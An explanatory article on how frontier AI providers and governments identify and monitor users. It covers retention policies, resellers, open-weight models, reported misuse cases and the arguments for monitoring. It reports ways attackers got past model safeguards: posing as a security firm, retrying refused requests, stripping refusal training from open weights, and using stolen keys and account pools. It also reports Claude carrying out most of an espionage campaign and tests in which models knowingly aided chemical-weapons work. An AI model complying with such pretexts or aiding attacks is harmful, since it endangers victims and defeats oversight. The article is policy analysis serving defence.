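# Government Monitoring of Frontier AI Users and Know-Your-Customer Rules

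## Who can see what people do with an AI model

Government monitoring of frontier AI users covers the existing and proposed rules by which a state learns who is using frontier models and what they are doing with them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; in 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Because that everyday meaning shifts with every release, lawmakers in New York and California set a fixed threshold, which covers any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

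Governments take an interest in how people use AI models because some people use them for serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or seeking help with a biological weapon, and hide their identity or purpose. One common response, borrowed from banking, is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a business to establish who its customers are and often to judge the risk they pose. Other measures go further and examine users' conversations with the model. What any of these measures can achieve depends on who already holds which information, and that varies a good deal with how a user reaches the model.

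### One request through a consumer app

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the question (the prompt) goes to OpenAI. OpenAI is the provider, the company that runs the model and lets others use it. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, and those chips may belong to a compute provider, a company that rents out such hardware.

The provider can see nearly everything. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists account details (name, contact details, date of birth and payment information), the user's IP address and the approximate location it reveals, the device and browser, and the prompts and uploaded files. OpenAI also says it monitors content to prevent misuse. However, the name is whatever the user typed, and confirming it requires a separate identity check, such as comparing it with a passport.

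OpenAI keeps a conversation until the user deletes it and then removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for banned accounts, legal demands and payment records. Anthropic applies the same 30 days to deleted chats with its Claude models, but its *How long do you store my data?* lists much longer periods for some cases. The company may keep chats for up to five years, in de-identified form, if the user lets it train on them, and for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking the rules. It can keep the scores those systems assign for seven years, which may be five years longer than it keeps the flagged chats.

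A compute provider can see much less of what people do with a model than the AI company can, because its customer is the AI company, not the person using the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help regulators, concludes that they hold records of their customers' identity, billing and hardware use, and can probably tell whether a large job is training a model or answering users. They cannot check the details of a customer's code or data without looking at them directly, and some sell "confidential computing" services that make this technically impossible. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposes identity rules for these companies, treats this limit as acceptable, even welcome, because the size of a hardware order is enough to trigger a check without opening anyone's files. The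 scheme is aimed at whoever trains or deploys a very large model, and a compute provider's records are almost no use for finding one ChatGPT user with bad intentions.

### The same request through a business

Many people use a model through another business, such as a bank with an AI assistant or a law firm with a research tool, which passes their prompts to the model through a programming interface (API). The provider's customer is then the business. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that the business attach an identifier for each end user. In *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, OpenAI asks the business to hash the username or email address first, which means replacing it with a scrambled string that is always the same for the same person. OpenAI can then tell, for example, that one person sent forty suspicious requests, without learning who that person is.

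By default, OpenAI logs its business customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. A business can apply for a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI approves these agreements customer by customer, and a business that gets one becomes responsible for ensuring that its own users follow the rules.

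Monitoring continues under a no-retention agreement. OpenAI's automated systems still check each request as it passes through. The company still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law obliges it to report them, and it reserves the right to withdraw the agreement from particular customers, for particular models, if it needs to investigate a severe risk. But the provider no longer stores transcripts, so it cannot compare today's request with last week's or hand over a conversation if the police ask later.

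In 2026 that gap became a commercial problem. Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default on the models listed in its *Covered Models*, starting with Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request alone will miss it. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, told the company that such models were difficult to use. Anthropic has since designed an alternative in which the logs sit in the customer's own cloud storage, software searches them, and any alert goes to the customer's staff. In the meantime, eligible businesses have a no-retention option. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a similar system, in which OpenAI staff would learn an alert's category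 and severity but not the words that triggered it. If these designs spread, an investigator who wants the text of a flagged conversation will have to ask the customer, such as a bank or law firm, because the AI company will not be able to read it.

A business can use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS. AWS is then both the provider and the compute provider. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and that people may review whatever its software flags. Anthropic requires this retention, but AWS does the review itself, and AWS's *Data retention* states that the content does not go to the model's developer.

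### Resellers, and models at home

A reseller or other intermediary can hide the user more thoroughly. The search company DuckDuckGo offers a chat service that passes prompts to OpenAI, Anthropic and others. DuckDuckGo explains in *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* that it removes the IP address, so every request seems to come from DuckDuckGo, and that the model companies have agreed to delete the text right after replying, with narrow exceptions. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, forwards at most a hashed identity. If a business sends no such identity, all its users look like a single account to the provider, and a block provoked by one user can shut out the rest.

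Some sellers of access to frontier models are harder to find than companies with names and published policies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial services that sell access using the seller's own credentials, often to people in places where the official companies do not sell, such as China. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17. A provider that checked the account holder would, at best, have identified the reseller, not the customers. The customers could not be sure which model they were using either, since nearly half of the 24 connections that Zhang and colleagues tested failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. They found the services through the code behind academic papers, so their work shows that the market exists and that researchers use it, but not how many criminals do.

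Then there is the person who needs no provider. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, are published for anyone to download. Someone who runs such a model on a home computer opens no account, pays no AI company and sends no prompt over the internet. Short of seizing the device, nobody else can see the conversation, as de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, observes of local models generally. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts it a little more cautiously: monitoring is often, though not always, infeasible for the developers of open models. The caution is right, since many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, and a hosting company can usually keep logs like any other provider. (Not in every case. One host that DuckDuckGo uses runs them inside sealed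 hardware that it cannot look into.)

How much a duty that binds only the providers of closed models can cover depends on how good open models are. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The largest open models need more than a home computer to run. Epoch AI has estimated that models able to run on a single top-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and perhaps somewhat longer in real use, because developers of small models tend to tune them to the tests. On these figures, the duty covers a given level of ability for some months before people can get much the same ability from an open model.

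### Four measures

Public debate tends to run together four things that a government might want:

- **Identifying users:** establishing who is behind an account.
- **Monitoring their use:** examining what they ask and receive, by software or by people, to find misuse.
- **Reporting them:** telling an authority about a particular user or what that user did.
- **Giving the state access to records:** letting officials obtain stored information about users, on request or directly.

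A company can check users' identities, scan their prompts, report them to the police or store their conversations without doing the other three. For example, four companies might each take only one of these measures, and a user might ask each company's chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. Company A copied the user's passport at sign-up and never looks at conversations, so it knows who the user is but not what they asked. Company B lets people sign up under invented names but scans every prompt, so it blocks this one without knowing who sent it. Company C neither checks names nor scans prompts, but when the user's flatmate sends it a screenshot of the conversation, it passes the screenshot to the police. Company D stores conversations so that users can return to them. It never reads them, but it hands this one over when police arrive with a warrant.

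Actual laws also treat these measures separately. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to look for it. De Mello Barreto points out that a company with a duty to report but no duty to search may prefer not to search. Keeping records is also distinct from reporting. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that compute providers should in many cases hold information themselves and release it only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. Access also depends on retention, because a right to see records is of little use when a no-retention agreement means there are none.

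### The range of government positions

The least intrusive option for a government is to impose no duty and let companies decide whom to check, what to read and when to call the police. US federal law was near this point when de Mello Barreto described it in March 2025. Providers had legal ways to pass on information about threats but no clear obligation to do so. A government can instead require companies to report whatever they happen to discover, as the child-abuse law does. It can require them to identify customers and keep records, as the United States has required of banks since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, but make officials go through legal process before they see anything. It can also require companies to search. The most intrusive option is direct access, where officials consult the records themselves without putting each request to the company. Governments can combine these options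 and apply them to every user or only to people who want the most dangerous capabilities.

AI providers already hold a great deal of information about their users and search much of it, under rules they wrote and can change. The central choice for a government is how much of this to make compulsory. It can leave the arrangement alone, set terms for it, or obtain the results itself. The further it goes, the more it may learn about both people who are hiding something harmful and everyone else.

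### Rules for developers, and reports that name no user

Some of the best-known AI laws regulate how companies that build frontier models conduct themselves, but do not require those companies to monitor or identify their users. Examples are California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 requires these developers to publish a transparency report for each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standard for these documents, and a developer could produce them without knowing who its users are. In the text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate writes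 that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while public bodies verify what they claim, and notes that Illinois has adopted a similar law.

Both laws also provide for reports of "critical safety incidents". These reports cover the event rather than the user, though the two are easy to confuse because an incident may well begin with somebody misusing a model. The text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York requires the same four, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade. A developer might mention a user in the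 description, but nothing on the list calls for a name, an account or a transcript, which a duty to report users would be meant to collect. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and a bill analysis for the California Legislature specifies that the information in it will be anonymised and aggregated.

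## What covert misuse is and how much of it is known

Covert misuse is harmful use of a model by someone who hides their identity, their purpose, or both. De Mello Barreto defines misuse as people intentionally using AI to do dangerous and illegal things, which excludes accidents and systems that escape human control. A provider cannot observe a user's intention and has to infer it from the account and the text it sees.

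### Ways of hiding

Some users hide their identity by opening an account under a false name or using someone else's account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the password-like codes that a business's software uses to log in to a model. The traffic blended in with that of the keys' real owners, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Checking the owners' passports would not have exposed the hacktivist, because the owners had given their real identities.

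Others hide their purpose. A Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 told Claude it was a security company testing defences. Often users don't need to lie. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look up suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents to evade European export controls and get goods to Russian customers. Anthropic says each request looked ordinary by itself.

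People can also spread their use over several companies or over many sessions and accounts, the tactic that prompted Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. A Chinese app studio used several models to run a network of more than 20 dating apps. Claude chatted as more than 4,700 invented people, another model suggested replies for real people the studio had hired to make the apps look authentic, and a third produced pictures. At least 25,000 people talked to the invented ones in two weeks of April 2026. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that users could not be seen to be deceived or charged in any single conversation.

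### Cases that test the definition

A novelist who asks a chatbot how a villain might poison a city's water is not misusing it, because the novelist hides nothing and harms nobody. Someone who intends to poison the water could send the same message, and that would be covert misuse. The provider has only the message, so it cannot tell the two apart.

A security tester who uses an AI model to break into a client's systems without permission is misusing the model, even if the tester plans to report every flaw, because the owner never agreed to the risk. The misuse is covert if the tester tells the model that the client has consented. The provider has never seen the contract that would show whether this is true, and confirming that the tester works in security would not prove that the client consented. Security testing and data theft also overlap. One of the data thieves Anthropic investigated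 claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies the thief was also extorting.

A dissident who writes leaflets under a false name harms nobody, so this is not covert misuse, even in a country that bans the leaflets. If illegality alone were the test, a government could turn its critics into misusers by outlawing what they write. The dissident may still be breaking the provider's rules. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so anyone using it there has to conceal where they are, including the authorities. Three accounts that Anthropic ties to local Chinese security services used Claude to follow dissidents and petitioners, and one of them produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control".

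Some real cases are harder to judge than these. Virologists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude reached it through disguised channels, and used it for research that could make viruses more dangerous or help to produce vaccines against them. They hid their identity, but Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. They might not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive science. It can be reasonable to call such people misusers because of the risk their work poses, without implying much about their motives.

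### Espionage, theft and weapons

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made public the best-known case, that of the Chinese group that posed as a security firm. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added software to spot similar abuse.

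By September 2026, Anthropic was finding attackers in every class it investigated who set the goal themselves and had AI agents do most of the breaking in. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money for not leaking it, stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also used an AI key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations, then published a service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

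Anthropic also found people using Claude to develop conventional weapons. A cell in northern Yemen had it write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why.

In each case Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, changed its safeguards and, where it thought appropriate, passed intelligence to authorities and other companies. A ban does not undo what the user has already gained. By the time it was banned, the Yemeni cell had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Bans also do not always last. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a reselling platform that served some of the virologists, but the operator regained access within days.

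Google also investigates break-ins for victims, so Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) can combine evidence from those investigations with what the company sees on its own model, Gemini. In the same month, Google announced that it had, for the first time, caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a tool for attacking a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this.

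### Copying the models themselves

The largest numbers come from a different sort of misuse, distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The law and policy site Just Security reports that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

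The bans did not end the practice. Between May and July, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, roughly nine times the February total for all three companies. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. Anthropic now requires proof of identity from some accounts that show signs of this kind of abuse.

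Other evidence supports the general picture. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in July 2026, to extract the private reasoning its models produce before answering. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* covers an advisory in which three US security agencies made similar accusations against named companies. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models, so the practice is not limited to China.

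Copying a model most obviously harms the company that built it, and a government need not monitor the public to protect Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic argues that the danger is wider because the copy inherits the model's abilities but not its safeguards. In its own research, distillation helped a model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. The finding is serious if it holds up, but it comes from the party with the most to lose from copying.

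The copying also affected people who had no part in it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed them its answers without telling them where the answers came from. One customer, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, revealed internal code and live passwords this way. The engineer had chosen a Chinese model and had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving the conversation.

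### Propaganda

OpenAI's recent cases are mostly influence operations, attempts to sway opinion while concealing who is behind them. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian group. The Russian group ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines. OpenAI banned both groups' accounts and informed the authorities.

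OpenAI rated the Russian operation five on a six-step scale of how far propaganda spreads, making it the first operation at that level it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making the propaganda. The operation would probably have existed without ChatGPT.

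Most operations reach far fewer people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, that seems to have found only small audiences. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. In Anthropic's cases, the operations that reached more people had a state broadcaster or a radio station to carry their material.

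### Why nobody can give a rate

These reports cannot give the share of users who covertly misuse a model, because that would require counting the misusers nobody caught. If a company bans 50 hacking groups one year and 100 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired better investigators.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The broadcaster WDBO pointed out that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report. A company in that position has reasons to look vigilant and reasons not to publicize how much its product has helped criminals, so it is hard to say which way the selection is biased.

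Some cases certainly go unnoticed, at least for a while. Anthropic learned only through a tip from an outside research group that a Russian-speaking user was producing daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In one of the Chinese security-service cases, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. De Mello Barreto judges that documented incidents are probably a small part of the total. These examples fit that view, but they can't show how many cases remain undetected.

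Even the detected cases are hard to count. Thousands of the accounts Anthropic banned were part of one company's copying campaign, while a single account in one of its biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Misuse may also be a small part of someone's otherwise ordinary work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work.

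The closest thing to a rate of covert misuse comes from Anthropic, which searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as good. This is more informative than a list of the worst cases because Anthropic fixed the period and the kind of user in advance and reported the harmless results too. But the search covers only activity Anthropic could connect to those institutions, which are hardly typical of users in general.

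A better estimate would need evidence from outside the company. Suppose police seized the computers used in 20 AI-assisted break-ins, without relying on the provider's tips to find the users, and learned that the provider had already flagged eight of them. That would suggest that the provider catches roughly 40% of such users. Without such a comparison, a government deciding whether to require monitoring has good evidence that covert misuse exists but very little evidence of how common it is.

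### How much the models help attackers

Rare misuse may still justify strong measures if each case could do enough damage. The relevant measure is then uplift, the difference between what an attacker can do with a model and what they could have done without it.

The evidence of uplift is fairly strong for cyberattacks. One intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The French-speaking hacktivist built the whole look-up service alone. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of the automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state or an amateur is behind it.

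Anthropic estimates uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no control group showing what the same attackers could do without Claude. It also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. This seems slightly at odds with the newly discovered flaws, but most of the break-ins did begin in familiar ways, such as through stolen passwords or unpatched devices. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with what they stole. The model mainly replaced labour, which is still serious because it lets a small group attack many more victims at once.

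These cases probably understate what the best models could do. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which it credits to their safeguards. But Fable was available for only about three months of the period, so finding none is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold.

The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner, and the possible harm is much greater. In Anthropic's tests, its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says the evidence is no longer certain for current models, so it launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

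The cases from real use are consistent with that. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, a user of the more capable Opus 5 took about an hour to obtain a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, though the same knowledge could help someone trying to preserve or strengthen one. Having a written plan also doesn't mean someone can carry it out in a laboratory, and Anthropic does not present these cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

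A model's willingness to help does not show how useful its help would be. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that, in tests published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". The tests showed that the safeguards could fail in certain settings, but not that anyone would have come closer to a working weapon. Researchers would have to test that by comparing people attempting the relevant laboratory tasks with and without a current model, and Anthropic's case studies cannot substitute for such a trial.

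## The arguments for monitoring users and for leaving them alone

The case for making AI companies monitor their users rests on five premises:

1. A few people misusing models covertly could cause very large harm.
2. The models' own refusals will not stop all of them.
3. Monitoring would reach enough of them, early enough to matter.
4. The costs, including lost privacy and innocent users wrongly flagged, are acceptable.
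5. Companies will not do enough unless a government makes them.

Anyone who rejects one of these has a reason to oppose the requirement, but what else they oppose depends on which one they reject. A person who doubts only the fifth, for example, may accept Anthropic reading flagged chats and object only to a law requiring it.

### Could a few people do so much harm?

De Mello Barreto singles out engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure as potentially catastrophic misuses. Sceptics question the pathogen risk more, because someone who knows how to make a virus may still fail to make it in the laboratory.

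The best test so far gives the sceptics some support. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes how the group gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half also had mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The full paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% of the internet-only group.

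That is about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the other measures, and the models it used are now more than a year old. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on problems solved at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on tasks that allowed up to 13 hours.

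The two results are consistent if models help with planning but cannot pass on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, though making explosives is only partly comparable to making a virus. But the premise could hold even if novices fail. A trained biologist who lacks one part of a plan needs much less help than a novice, and these trials did not measure how much a model would help such a person.

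### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most far-reaching philosophical argument for surveillance does not depend on what today's models can do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

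Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists learned this only after they had thought of the chain reaction, and Bostrom attributes our survival to luck.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

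The argument for surveillance starts from the variety of human motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because a handful could be enough. If the necessary materials were everywhere, restricting them would fail too, and a state would have to watch everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who started preparing.

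To show what this could involve, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It would take years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning before a black ball, so a government that waited for a clear threat could be too late.

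Bostrom does not recommend building it. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. He also warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", and told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok argues against Bostrom that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent catastrophe. Good enough vaccines or protective equipment could also stop an engineered pandemic, and a state that sees everything may still fail to act, or may even create pandemics to stay in power. Some readers replied that a black ball is, by definition, something those defences fail against. That reply preserves Bostrom's logic but makes his hypothesis harder to use, because a government looking at a dangerous new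 technology can't tell whether it is a black ball or something for which nobody has made a vaccine yet.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that inventions do not come out of an urn at random, so researchers could map which lines of work lead to dangerous technologies and deal with them early. He also suspects that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, because totalitarian rule radicalises people. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel illustrates the effect but is not evidence of its size. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to a wider habit of treating more and more of life, including scientific research, as a threat to secure against. They consider Bostrom's paper the most dramatic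 sign of where that habit leads.

Even if Bostrom is right, his hypothesis gives only limited support to monitoring AI users. His argument requires a system that misses almost nobody, and reading the prompts sent to a few companies would miss anyone who used a downloaded model or no model at all. Such monitoring is closer to the partial measures he suggests for biology, such as background checks on laboratory staff, which he expects to cover only some dangers and perhaps only for a time.

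### Would refusals be enough?

If a model never helped anyone build a weapon, nobody would need to know who had asked for help. Safeguards have also improved, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models in the few months it examined.

Refusals work badly against someone who can keep trying. If a model refuses 99% of attempts at a forbidden question and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^100). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking a few more times. In the study of computer-based biology problems, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

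Monitoring makes it risky to keep retrying a refused request, because a company that notices the tenth attempt can ban the user before the hundredth. An automatic limit on retries could prevent some of these attempts without anybody reading a conversation, but it would not catch requests that look innocent one at a time, like those of the Moscow procurement manager who used Claude to evade export controls. No single request of this kind gives grounds for refusal, so somebody has to look at the pattern to detect the misuse.

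### Where the misusers would go

The most serious objection to monitoring is that people who want to misuse a model can move to a service that nobody monitors. De Mello Barreto points out that users can switch after a ban. They can choose a company that watches less closely, a foreign company outside the law's reach, or an open-weight model.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. AISI explains that once a developer has published the weights, it permanently loses the ability to ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse requests.

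How much a misuser loses by switching to an open model depends on the gap between open and closed models, which Epoch AI and several other groups have measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for cyber ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

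| Date (2026) | What the comparison covers | How far open models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December | Overall ability, best open model | 93 days | Raschka |

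It is not clear that the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so its July figure was an improvement for open models, but Epoch AI's later figure, which comes from different tests, is back within the old range. The gap also changes with each release. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared.

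A few months' delay still leaves an attacker with a capable tool. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model from November 2025, and a full-length run cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Someone who switched from one of those models to GLM-5.2 would lose some ability but might save money.

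Suppose closed models first become able to help with a certain attack in January, and open models in June. For those five months, anyone who wants that help has to use a closed model, which a monitoring law can reach. From June, careful attackers can switch to open models. Monitoring would still cover any newer abilities closed models had gained since January, but it would no longer cover this attack well. AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

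Supporters of monitoring can reply that many misusers don't switch to open models. State-backed hackers and extortionists used Claude in 2026 although strong open models were available, perhaps because Claude was better or easier to use. People who run the largest open models through a hosting company may still leave logs. This is a good reply, but Anthropic's reports can't show how many people had already left. People with the most serious plans also have the most reason to be careful, so even if only a tenth of misusers left a monitored service, they might account for half of the danger.

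A single country cannot do much about this by restricting its own developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, and Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier. If the United States had banned open weights, the 93-day gap would be the same. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models.

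### Would companies do it anyway?

AI companies already do much of this monitoring by choice, so a law may be unnecessary. Ball argues that government regulators are unlikely to adapt fast enough and prefers incentives. Under Ball's proposal, developers could volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball suggests that this system might encourage safeguards such as monitoring for illicit requests.

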